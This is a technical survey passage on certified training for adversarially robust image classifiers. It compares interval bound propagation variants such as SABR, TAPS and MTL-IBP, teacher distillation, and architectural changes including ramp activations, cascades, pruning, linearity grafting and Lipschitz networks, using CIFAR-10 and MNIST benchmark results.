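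They also suggest ordering the training images by difficulty, because the certified methods tend to fail on the same ones. All the schedules above raise the radius at the same rate for every image. A schedule that raised it later for the hardest images might keep useful units active for longer, but images that no network can certify at the full radius would still shrink the weights at the end.

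## Does training on a weaker bound help?

Training on a weaker bound greatly improves certified accuracy at small perturbation radii but hardly changes it at large ones. The methods behind these results train on an estimate that can fall below the true robust loss, then use a stronger verifier to prove robustness.

### Why the training loss need not be a bound

A certificate depends only on the finished network, not on how it was trained. Training with a loss that underestimates the robust loss therefore can't make a certificate false, though it can produce a network whose robustness is harder to prove.

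The strongest verifiers use branch and bound. They first bound the margins with a linear relaxation. If these bounds are too loose to prove robustness, they pick an unstable ReLU unit and split the problem into two cases, with the unit on and with it off. The unit is linear in each case, so the relaxation is exact for that unit. They keep splitting until they have proved every case, an attack has found a misclassified input, or time has run out. Each split can double the number of cases, so training still has to keep unstable units rare.

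Training on a weaker bound makes the proofs harder. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues could neither attack nor certify 0.1 percent of the images at 2/255 with their IBP network. With MTL-IBP, one of the weaker-bound methods, this share was 3.3 percent, even with 1,000 seconds per image. Most proofs need far less time. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, they found the same best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy, and total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

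### SABR: a smaller box

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, the method from the first section that applies interval bound propagation (IBP) only to a small box around an attacked point. The box has radius λε, and SABR moves it inwards if part of it would lie outside the allowed region.

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. If $m(x')$ is the margin at the centre of the box and $w(\lambda\varepsilon)$ is the amount by which IBP lowers it, training uses approximately

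$$M_{\text{SABR}} = m(x') - w(\lambda\varepsilon).$$

Suppose an image has a margin of 3, an attack lowers it to 1.5, and IBP over the full region lowers it by 5.5, to −2.5. If IBP's reduction shrinks in proportion to the box, it is only 0.55 at λ = 0.1. Subtracting that from the attacked margin of 1.5 leaves about 0.95, so the image that dominated the IBP loss now adds only a moderate amount.

The penalty shrinks faster than the box. A very small box leaves nearly every ReLU unit either active or inactive, and only the active ones pass on width. If a fifth of the units are active, the ReLU layer multiplies the average width by 0.2. A very large box makes almost all units unstable, and the factor approaches 0.5. Müller and colleagues prove that the average width after a ReLU grows more than proportionally with the width before it when negative interval centres are more common than positive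 ones. They observed this imbalance in trained networks.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a small box still penalised the network too much, so SABR also shrinks the intervals at each ReLU by a constant factor. Mao and colleagues found that propagation tightness in IBP depends mainly on the size of the box that training propagates, rather than on the radius at which the network should be robust. This supports treating λ as a control on how strongly the bound constrains the weights.

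### TAPS: an attack on the later layers

IBP's errors multiply from layer to layer, so stopping IBP partway through the network also weakens the penalty. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which passes intervals through the first layers only. A PGD attack then searches the resulting box of hidden values for the combination that most damages the output of the remaining layers.

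The box contains combinations of hidden values that no allowed input can produce, which biases the estimate upward, but the attack may miss the worst combination in the box, which biases it downward. TAPS runs a separate attack for each rival class. Training on MNIST at radius 0.3 collapsed with a single attack for all classes and only one ReLU layer in the attacked part.

Training the first layers requires gradients for the ends of the hidden intervals, which the attack doesn't supply in a usable form. TAPS therefore passes each hidden value's gradient to the nearer end of its interval, scaled by how close the value is to that end. A value at the lower end passes its full gradient, a value a quarter of the way up passes half, and a value in the middle passes none.

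The penalty in TAPS depends partly on where IBP stops and the attack takes over. If the attack covers no ReLU layers, TAPS is plain IBP. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, giving more layers to the attack raised natural and adversarial accuracy, and a strong verifier could turn most of this gain into higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, moving one ReLU layer to the attacked part helped, but moving more caused a sudden drop in certified accuracy, which then recovered slowly without regaining its peak. Mao and colleagues suspect that the remaining IBP penalty dominated training, which had also become harder to optimise.

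The other control exists because TAPS multiplies its loss by the IBP loss, so that an image with a low value of either adds little. A weight sets how strongly the TAPS part influences the gradient. These results are for MNIST at radius 0.3:

| Weight of the TAPS part | Natural | Adversarial | Certified | Average proof time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss only | 97.60% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
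| 1 | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% | 4.5 s |
| 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
| 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 15.7 s |
| 15 | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% | 42.8 s |
| 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |

Certified accuracy peaked at a weight of 5, while adversarial accuracy kept rising up to 15 as the networks became harder to verify. The IBP penalty therefore makes the network robust and makes that robustness provable, but provability requires a larger penalty. With the TAPS loss alone, the verifier took 817 seconds per image on average and certified only 17.5 percent of the digits it had time to check.

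SABR weakens the penalty in every layer, while TAPS weakens it only in the later ones. STAPS combines the two methods by passing SABR's small box through the first layers and running an adversarial attack on the rest.

### MTL-IBP: a weighted sum

MTL-IBP is the simplest of these methods. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, compute the loss under attack and the IBP loss separately and add them:

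$$L = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The setting α controls the penalty directly, from adversarial training at 0 to plain IBP at 1. In the example above, the attack margin was 1.5 and the IBP margin −2.5. With two classes, the logistic loss is about five times as sensitive to a small change in the margin at −2.5 as at 1.5. The IBP term supplies about 5 percent of the combined sensitivity at α = 0.01, compared with 84 percent at α = 0.5. Its influence on the weights is probably larger than these figures suggest, because IBP margins usually change more than attack margins when the weights change.

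The best value of α, the weight on the bound, depends heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at radius 2/255, and around 0.5 at 8/255. The larger radius needed at least fifty times as much weight on the bound, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger radius always calls for a weaker penalty.

A variant called CC-IBP mixes the margins instead of the losses. With α = 0.01, the example's margins give 0.99 × 1.5 − 0.01 × 2.5 = 1.46, and CC-IBP applies the loss to that number. The choice of formula seems to matter little, because SABR performed about as well as De Palma and colleagues' own methods when they tuned it themselves on two larger datasets.

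### Is a closer estimate a better one?

A smaller box or a lower α weakens the penalty and may also bring the estimate closer to the true robust loss. SABR and TAPS are both designed to give a closer estimate. On a small MNIST network, where an exact calculation was possible, SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's error was about a fifth of SABR's.

De Palma and colleagues tested whether the closest estimate of the robust loss gives the best network. They held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained networks with SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP at five settings each. They approximated the robust loss with the bound that branch and bound reached after 15 seconds per rival class, on 100 held-out images. The best networks, judged by the sum of natural loss and this bound, did not always have the closest estimate. The best settings overestimated the robust loss at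 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

The result at 2/255 is stronger than the one at 8/255. Branch and bound never gives less than the true robust loss, so a training loss above the branch-and-bound value, as at 2/255, is also above the true loss. At 8/255, the training loss is below the branch-and-bound value but might still be above the true loss. *CTBENCH* also provides evidence against closeness as the main explanation, since TAPS certified fewer images than SABR at 2/255. However, its networks are larger than the one on which TAPS had the smaller error.

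### The methods under equal conditions

Published comparisons often pit a carefully tuned new method against an old result for IBP. *CTBENCH* tunes every method and checks all the networks with the same verifier. For CIFAR-10 it gives these accuracies:

| Method | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
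| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

At radius 2/255, all four methods that mix IBP with attacks certify at least five percentage points more than IBP, which supports the first section's conclusion that IBP is over-regularised at this radius. The pattern is similar on TinyImageNet at radius 1/255, where IBP certifies 19.82 percent and MTL-IBP certifies 27.73 percent.

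The ranking of the four methods is less certain than their lead over IBP. In later runs at 2/255, De Palma found average certified accuracies of 63.54 percent for SABR and 63.21 percent for MTL-IBP, with overlapping confidence intervals.

At 8/255, by contrast, the four methods lie within 0.2 points of IBP in certified accuracy, less than the usual variation between runs, so the comparison shows no over-regularisation there. MNIST at radius 0.3 shows how a weak baseline can make a difference seem real. In published results, IBP certified 93.10 percent and the best newer methods 93.62 percent. Under *CTBENCH*'s conditions, the figures were 93.80 and 93.95 percent. Plain IBP with good settings did better than TAPS did at the peak in the earlier table.

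Kaulen and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the bound is too strong at 8/255. They searched over many IBP settings at once, including the training radius, and found that training at a radius larger than the test radius, which strengthens the penalty, gave higher certified accuracy. However, many of their best IBP settings also kept part of the loss on unperturbed images, so the larger radius may partly have made up for the reduced weight on the bound. Their CROWN-IBP settings also suggest that the bound is not too strong at 8/255. CROWN-IBP did better at 2/255 with more of the linear relaxation at the end of training, but at 8/255 it had to end almost entirely on IBP.

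Even the gain in natural accuracy at 8/255 may be smaller than it appears in the table. Kaulen and colleagues point out that the settings used in *CTBENCH* often favour certified accuracy. When they compared whole ranges of trade-offs, the differences in natural accuracy were much smaller. Among networks with high natural accuracy, IBP and CROWN-IBP had the highest certified accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP led only where certified accuracy was the priority. Adding the natural loss to IBP training also reduces the weight given to the bound, so it may provide much of the benefit of the newer methods without requiring an attack during training.

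### Tightness and certified accuracy

*CTBENCH* plots certified accuracy against propagation tightness and shows the same division between small and large radii. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero, which means very loose interval bounds. At the large radii, tightness was much higher overall, networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy, and the best network was not necessarily the one with the lowest tightness.

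The perfect ranking at small radii comes from only a few methods, which differ in more than the strength of their bounds. The ranking also can't hold at the lowest tightness, because adversarial training produces very low tightness, yet the verifier proves almost none of those networks' answers. Somewhere between MTL-IBP and adversarial training, loosening the constraint must start to reduce certified accuracy. This point seems to come earlier at a large radius, perhaps because more units become unstable and the verifier has more cases to split.

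Mao and colleagues conclude that training should reduce regularisation "cleverly", especially at large radii. The plots support the advice about large radii less well than the general advice, because they don't show that any reduction would raise certified accuracy there.

### Overfitting under a strong bound

Mao and colleagues often found overfitting with published settings and countered it with an explicit l1 penalty on the weights. Almost every method then beat its published certified accuracy. This suggests that the bound does not over-regularise every part of a network, since overfitting should then be rare.

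This improvement can't be credited to the l1 penalty alone, because other parts of training changed too. In the first section's comparison, which changed only the penalty, adding it raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 by about half a percentage point. Even this small gain is surprising if plain IBP was already too restrictive at that radius.

A small linear classifier can have both problems at once. For the useful feature in the second section, $yx$ is 1 on 80 percent of the examples and −2 on the rest. Its average is 0.4, so training at ε = 0.5 discards the feature. Suppose there are 20 training examples with exactly these proportions, and 1,000 other features that are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of $yx$ for each noise feature has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so about 25 of them will exceed 0.5 in absolute value by chance. Training tends to discard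 the useful feature and give weight to some of the noise. The resulting classifier does well on its 20 examples and poorly on new ones.

In a deep network, the bound and the l1 penalty restrict different things. Training with IBP discourages hidden units from combining in ways that loosen its intervals, which can rule out useful functions. But IBP computes these intervals only around training images. A unit that is inactive around all of them adds no width there, however large its weights, and may still switch on for a new image. The bound also has less effect on the weights when margins are large, whereas an l1 penalty acts on every weight throughout training. The best combination can therefore be a weaker bound with a stronger l1 penalty, as in *CTBENCH*'s settings for MTL-IBP at 2/255.

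Overfitting to the training images is therefore not evidence against over-regularisation by the bound. But it does mean that "less regularisation" is too broad a remedy, because a network may need less of one kind of regularisation and more of another.

### Learning from an attack-trained network

The most successful recent methods keep the mixed losses and add guidance from a second network. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (February 2026) trained one CNN-7 with PGD and used it as the teacher for another, the student, which trained with CC-IBP. The method, CC-Dist, adds a loss that penalises the distance between the two networks' values in the last hidden layer. The teacher's values are computed on the unperturbed image, and the student's use the same mixture of attack and interval bounds as CC-IBP.

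At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher raised average natural accuracy over six runs from 79.83 to 81.59 percent and average certified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. Certified accuracy is about the same as MTL-IBP's in *CTBENCH*, but natural accuracy is almost three points higher. The two studies used different verifiers, so a small difference between their results would mean little.

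At 8/255, the teacher raised natural accuracy from 54.13 to 55.18 percent. Certified accuracy went from 34.89 to 35.05 percent, a change well within the confidence intervals. The same kind of guidance also did not improve certified accuracy at this radius when De Palma added it to SABR and MTL-IBP.

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, increasing the weight on the teacher kept raising natural and adversarial accuracy, but certified accuracy peaked at an intermediate weight and then fell. The teacher had 88.23 percent natural accuracy, but the verifier certified it on only 1.2 percent of the first 500 test images. Copying the teacher too closely therefore brings back the features that make robustness hard to prove.

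*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* combines a teacher with IBP more simply. Its method, AD-CERT, compares final class scores instead of hidden values and leaves the IBP part of the loss unchanged.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at 8/255. At that perturbation size, the teacher, a ReLU network the same size as its student, withstood strong attacks on 41.62 percent of the images, about five points more than the student did. The limit may therefore be on proving robustness rather than achieving it, as with the EDAC-trained network in the fifth section.

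## Does changing the architecture help?

Several changes to the architecture raise certified accuracy, but some published gains are measured against weak baselines, and one relies on certificates that can be wrong. Each targets a different problem: units that switch off, a single network that has to handle every image, unstable units that make proofs hard, or layers that amplify perturbations.

### An activation that is flat at both ends

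A ReLU's output interval has zero width only when the unit is off, so training with interval bound propagation (IBP) can tighten the bounds by switching units off. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) observed that most units are off in networks trained with IBP or CROWN-IBP, and they believe this limits what the networks can represent. They call a unit "dead" if it is off for a given input and all its perturbations, which earlier sections call "inactive".

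They replace the ReLU with ParamRamp, a parameterised ramp function. A ramp rises like a ReLU and then levels off at a ceiling $r$:

$$\mathrm{Ramp}_r(z) = \min\big(\max(z, 0),\, r\big).$$

In the parameterised version, training can adjust $r$. The function outputs 0 on its lower flat part and $r$ on its upper one, so a unit can have a zero-width interval without being off.

Suppose the ceiling is 1 and a unit's value before the ramp lies between 0.3 and 1.3, so its output lies between 0.3 and 1. Raising the bias by 0.7 moves the input interval to between 1 and 2, which makes the output exactly 1. With a ReLU, the output interval would still have width 1 however far the bias rose. While the input interval straddles the ceiling, a higher bias raises the lower end of the output and leaves the upper end unchanged, so IBP either pushes the bias up or has no effect on it. This counteracts the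 downward push from images on which the interval straddles zero.

A ramp unit can therefore work as a yes-or-no feature, off for some images and at its ceiling for others, with exact bounds in both cases. But a unit at its ceiling for every image is no more informative than a dead unit, and its incoming weights get no gradient either. If a unit's input interval runs from below zero to above the ceiling, its output bounds are 0 and $r$, and small changes to the bias don't affect them. The ceiling stops intervals from exploding, but it can block the gradient early in training, when intervals are widest.

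Lyu and colleagues report that ParamRamp units take on more varied states than ReLUs, and that their networks achieved the best verified robustness at the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The paper also introduces a tighter verifier, linear bound propagation (LBP), so only comparisons that use the same verifier can isolate the effect of the activation.

Lyu and colleagues' work on verification also explains why, in the first section, CROWN failed on far more digits than IBP did when checking an IBP-trained network. IBP is a special case of CROWN, and they prove that CROWN is always tighter if it chooses suitable bounding lines. The high failure rate therefore came from the choice of lines, not from an inability of linear relaxations to handle the network. CROWN still needs more than 12 GB of memory to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer network, while the memory LBP needs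 grows only linearly with network size.

### Several networks in place of one

Wong and colleagues proposed cascades because they believed that over-regularisation left much of each network unused. They train one network with their linear relaxation, remove the training images it can certify, and train the next network on the rest. To classify a new image, the cascade runs the networks in order and returns the first label that comes with a certificate. These are their CIFAR-10 results for l-infinity perturbations, with the single network's error before the arrow and the cascade's after it:

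| Radius and network | Certified error | Natural error |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, small | 52.75% → 39.35% | 38.91% → 39.35% |
| 2/255, large | 46.59% → 38.84% | 31.28% → 36.08% |
| 2/255, ResNet | 46.11% → 36.41% | 31.72% → 35.93% |
| 8/255, small | 79.25% → 71.71% | 72.24% → 71.71% |
| 8/255, large | 83.43% → 79.24% | 80.56% → 79.14% |
| 8/255, ResNet | 78.22% → 70.95% | 71.33% → 70.77% |

At 2/255, a cascade of small networks had a lower certified error than a single ResNet with 17 times as many units as each small network. Dividing the images between networks therefore helped more than enlarging one network, which would be expected if the penalty prevents a single network from fitting all the images at once. But a cascade also has several chances to certify each image, which alone could add some certified images.

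The gain often comes with lower natural accuracy. The ResNet's natural error rose by 4.2 points at 2/255, and on MNIST at radius 0.3 the small network's rose from 14.87 to 33.64 percent. At 8/255, natural error fell slightly for all three networks. Cascades also need more computation for every prediction, because they compute robustness bounds to decide which network's answer to return.

More seriously, these certified errors may be too low. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) proves that a cascade can issue a false certificate even if every network in it is certified correctly. Suppose inputs are single numbers and the perturbation radius is 1. The first network answers "cat" above −0.5 and "dog" below it, and the second answers "dog" everywhere from −2 to 2. At input 0, the first network has no certificate because its answer changes at −0.5, which is within the radius,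 so the cascade returns the second network's certified "dog". At 0.8, the first network answers "cat" everywhere from −0.2 to 1.8, so the cascade returns "cat". An attacker can therefore change the cascade's answer by moving the input from 0 to 0.8, which is within the radius that the certificate at 0 covers.

The 36.41 percent is therefore not a proven limit on how often an attacker could make the cascade err. One fix would be to accept a certificate only if all the networks agree on the unperturbed image. A network that certifies its answer at a nearby input must give the same answer at the original one, so certified answers within the radius could not conflict under this rule. But the later networks train only on the leftover images and may often disagree with the first network on the rest, so the rule could remove much of the gain.

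Wong and colleagues also tested cascades on perturbations with bounded Euclidean (l2) norm. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, a cascade of small networks lowered certified error from 56.48 to 24.42 percent but raised natural error from 11.86 to 19.57 percent. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, cascading the ResNet lowered certified error from 48.04 to 41.44 percent. These certificates can be wrong for the same reason.

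### Does pruning show that idle units were harmful?

Removing a unit that outputs zero for every input and perturbation changes neither the network's outputs nor its bounds. If pruning improves a network, the gain must come from removing weights that had some effect or from the retraining that follows.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, tested several pruning methods on a seven-layer convolutional network. In the most common one, iterative magnitude pruning, they trained the network, removed the smallest fifth of the remaining convolutional weights, reset the others to their initial values and trained again. Sixteen rounds leave about 3 percent of the weights. These are their CIFAR-10 results, with CROWN-IBP as the certified training method and FGSM with an added regulariser as the attack-based one:

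| Training and radius | Weights kept | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, 2/255 | all | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Certified, 2/255 | 13% | 61.0% | 50.1% |
| Certified, 8/255 | all | 36.1% | 29.3% |
| Certified, 8/255 | 13% | 35.0% | 29.8% |
| Attacks only, 2/255 | all | 82.4% | 1.5% |
| Attacks only, 2/255 | 3% | 62.2% | 23.5% |

Pruning the attack-trained network lowered its adversarial accuracy from 68.6 to 55.4 percent and raised its certified accuracy by 22 points. The network became less robust but much easier to verify. Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable units generally fell as they pruned more, so the verifier had fewer cases to split.

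In certified training, pruning at 2/255 improved both accuracies by about seven points while keeping only 13 percent of the convolutional weights. The full network could represent the same classifier by setting the other weights to zero, so those weights must have made a good classifier harder to find or made the network generalise less well.

The weights that pruning removes can make training harder by widening the intervals, which grow faster with the number of inputs than ordinary signals do (see the sixth section). In a randomly initialised layer with independent inputs, keeping 13 percent of the weights multiplies the interval width by 0.13 but the typical signal by about 0.36, the square root of 0.13. Over five convolutional layers, this would make the intervals about 160 times narrower relative to the signals. Pruning may therefore help for the same reason as better initialisation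 and normalisation.

The baseline was also weak. In *CTBENCH*, CROWN-IBP certified 57.11 percent of images at 2/255 without pruning, more than any pruned network in this comparison. The network that Li and colleagues pruned has no batch normalisation after its hidden dense layer, and Shi and colleagues found that adding it there mattered in a similar network. The test used only 200 images, so the half-point gain at 8/255 is one image. Li and colleagues also reported the pruning level with the best verified accuracy, which favours pruning.

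Li and colleagues did better by combining pruning with a penalty on unstable units,

$$L_{\text{stable}} = -\tanh\!\left(1 + \frac{l\,u}{\gamma^2}\right),$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the unit's lower and upper bounds before the ReLU, and γ is the scale that batch normalisation applies to it. The product $lu$ is negative only for an unstable unit. With γ = 1, bounds of −2 and 2 give a penalty of nearly 1, while bounds of 1 and 3 give nearly −1. Dividing by γ² removes the effect of the normalisation scale, so the penalty falls mainly on unstable units in channels with a small γ, which the paper treats as unimportant. Certified accuracy reached 51.2 percent at 2/255 and 31.5 percent at 8/255, with natural accuracy of 62.2 and 39.0 percent.

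*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a later theoretical paper on reinforcement learning, goes further and proves that pruning alone never reduces certified robustness, though further training can enlarge the remaining weights and undo the benefit. This is easy to see for a bound that multiplies the layers' norms, because deleting a weight can't increase the sum of absolute weights in its row. But pruning can still increase the network's actual sensitivity. For example, a network that computes $x - x$ along two paths always outputs 0. Deleting one path leaves $x$ or $-x$, so the output now changes with the input, even though the norm bound on its sensitivity has fallen from 2 to 1.

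Pruning can also destroy performance without making the bound worse. In one of the same paper's simulated movement tasks, robustness rose until pruning had removed about 40 percent of the weights, after which ordinary performance fell. In another, robustness collapsed when pruning removed more than 50 percent.

### Making unstable units linear

A linear relaxation is exact for any linear unit, so a unit can be easy to verify without being off. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces selected ReLUs with a function $az + b$ whose slope and intercept training can adjust. The method targets unstable units rather than idle ones.

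They start from an attack-trained network and rank its units in two ways: by the number of images on which each is unstable, and by the size of the gradient at its output, a measure of how much the unit matters. They replace the units that are often unstable and matter little, then train the whole network for another 100 epochs. The table shows results for two CIFAR-10 networks at l-infinity radius 2/255, with certified accuracy measured on 1,000 images:

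| Network | ReLUs made linear | Natural | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B (4 layers) | none | 79.95% | 62.23% | 37.40% |
| CNN-B | 50% | 74.08% | 58.76% | 50.40% |
| CNN-B | 80% | 61.20% | 48.34% | 44.40% |
| ConvBig (7 layers) | none | 84.90% | 68.10% | 1.30% |
| ConvBig | 50% | 62.23% | 47.73% | 39.12% |
| ConvBig | 80% | 55.20% | 44.27% | 41.00% |

As with pruning, the networks lose natural and adversarial accuracy but become much easier to verify. In ConvBig, replacing half the units reduced the share of unstable units from 17.75 to 4.32 percent. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen units left 12.23 percent unstable and gave a certified accuracy of only 3.90 percent. Replacing too many units leaves the network too close to a linear function, and fewer images could be certified for CNN-B with 80 percent of its units replaced than with 50 percent.

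Chen and colleagues also fixed half of CNN-B's units at zero, choosing them by the same method. The resulting network certified 48.40 percent of the images and had 73.19 percent natural accuracy. Fixing the units at zero raised certified accuracy by 11 percentage points, and replacing them with adjustable lines instead added only 2 more. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing instability, not from keeping the replaced units useful. The learned slopes fit this explanation, because they centred on values between 0.1 and 0.3, closer to the slope of an inactive ReLU than to that of an active one.

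For a network trained with IBP, this suggests that inactive units are mostly a by-product of making the network verifiable, though switching them off completely does slight harm. However, making a unit linear would help IBP less than it helps a linear relaxation, because the unit still passes on an interval and IBP does not track how that interval depends on others.

Chen and colleagues report that CNN-B with half its units replaced took 1.13 hours to train, compared with 16.26 hours for certified training of the same network. The grafted network had 2.85 points higher certified accuracy and 16 points higher natural accuracy. The weaker-bound methods in the previous section did even better, but they used a larger network.

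Grafting also makes some larger networks verifiable. A network with 17.2 million weights had so many unstable units that the verifier ran out of memory. Replacing half of the network's units allowed the verifier to certify 28.30 percent of the images, but reduced natural accuracy from 90.68 to 62.62 percent.

### Layers that cannot amplify a perturbation

The 1-Lipschitz networks in the fifth section have a built-in limit, called a Lipschitz bound, on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If every layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such networks provide certificates with a single forward pass.

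The choice of norm determines the design. For l-infinity perturbations, one option is a distance neuron, which computes

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b,$$

the largest difference between any coordinate of the input and the same coordinate of a learned vector $w$, plus a bias. If $w$ is (0.2, 0.7) and $x$ is (0.5, 0.6), the distance is 0.3. Changing each coordinate of $x$ by up to 0.1 keeps the distance between 0.2 and 0.4, because the distance to a fixed point can't change by more than the input moves. In a network built entirely from these neurons, each final score can move by at most ε. The predicted class is therefore certain if its score leads every other score by more than 2ε.

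Distance neurons avoid two of the problems with certified ReLU training. The vector $w$ is a location rather than a multiplier, so moving it towards zero doesn't tighten the bound. The neurons also have no region where they are permanently off. But each neuron's gradient reaches only the coordinate with the largest difference between the input and $w$. In the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, each neuron would usually adjust just one of its 3,072 location values for each image, which can make training slow.

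For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, the usual approach limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLUs work poorly under this limit because an inactive ReLU blocks its part of the gradient. If half the units in each layer are off, a typical gradient shrinks by a factor of about 1.4 per layer, or 8 over six layers. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but here they would exceed the limit.

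For example, a ReLU network can compute $|x|$ by adding $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but meeting the Euclidean limit requires scaling the weights in both layers down to $1/\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the output to $|x|/2$. Sorting the two hidden values instead of applying ReLUs gives $|x|/\sqrt{2}$ and $-|x|/\sqrt{2}$. Subtracting the second from the first, with weights of $1/\sqrt{2}$, gives exactly $|x|$. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of the gradient and never switches a unit off.

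Networks with Euclidean bounds have improved considerably since the early relaxations. Wong and colleagues' single ResNet, with 4.2 million weights, certified 51.96 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that AOL, a network from 2022, certified 49.0 percent at three times that radius, with a natural accuracy of 71.6 percent. AOL has 136 million weights, so its size may account for some of the improvement.

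But among the earlier networks in that comparison, more weights do not always mean higher certified accuracy. SLL, with 236 million weights, had 73.3 percent natural accuracy and 47.1 percent certified accuracy at the radius used for AOL. On TinyImageNet, BRONet certified 12.1 percent at the largest radius with 75 million weights, while LiResNet certified 8.9 percent with 83 million. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

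*LipNeXt* tests scale more directly by varying depth, width and the amount of data, and its title claims scaling to a billion parameters. It reports the best results on nearly every measure for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, although AOL still certifies more CIFAR-10 images at 108/255. This evidence that Lipschitz networks can use extra capacity is stronger than any the fifth section gave for IBP. That section also described 1-Lipschitz networks that fitted CIFAR-10 but lacked the data to generalise, so larger networks may also need more images.

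These Euclidean results can be compared with the l-infinity results for IBP only indirectly, using the fact that a Euclidean certificate implies an l-infinity certificate with a smaller radius. On a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers every change of up to 1.95/255 per colour value. AOL's 49.0 percent therefore holds at almost the l-infinity radius of 2/255, where *CTBENCH*'s IBP network certified 55.99 percent and its MTL-IBP network 64.41 percent. Covering an l-infinity radius of 8/255 in this way would require a Euclidean radius about four times as large.
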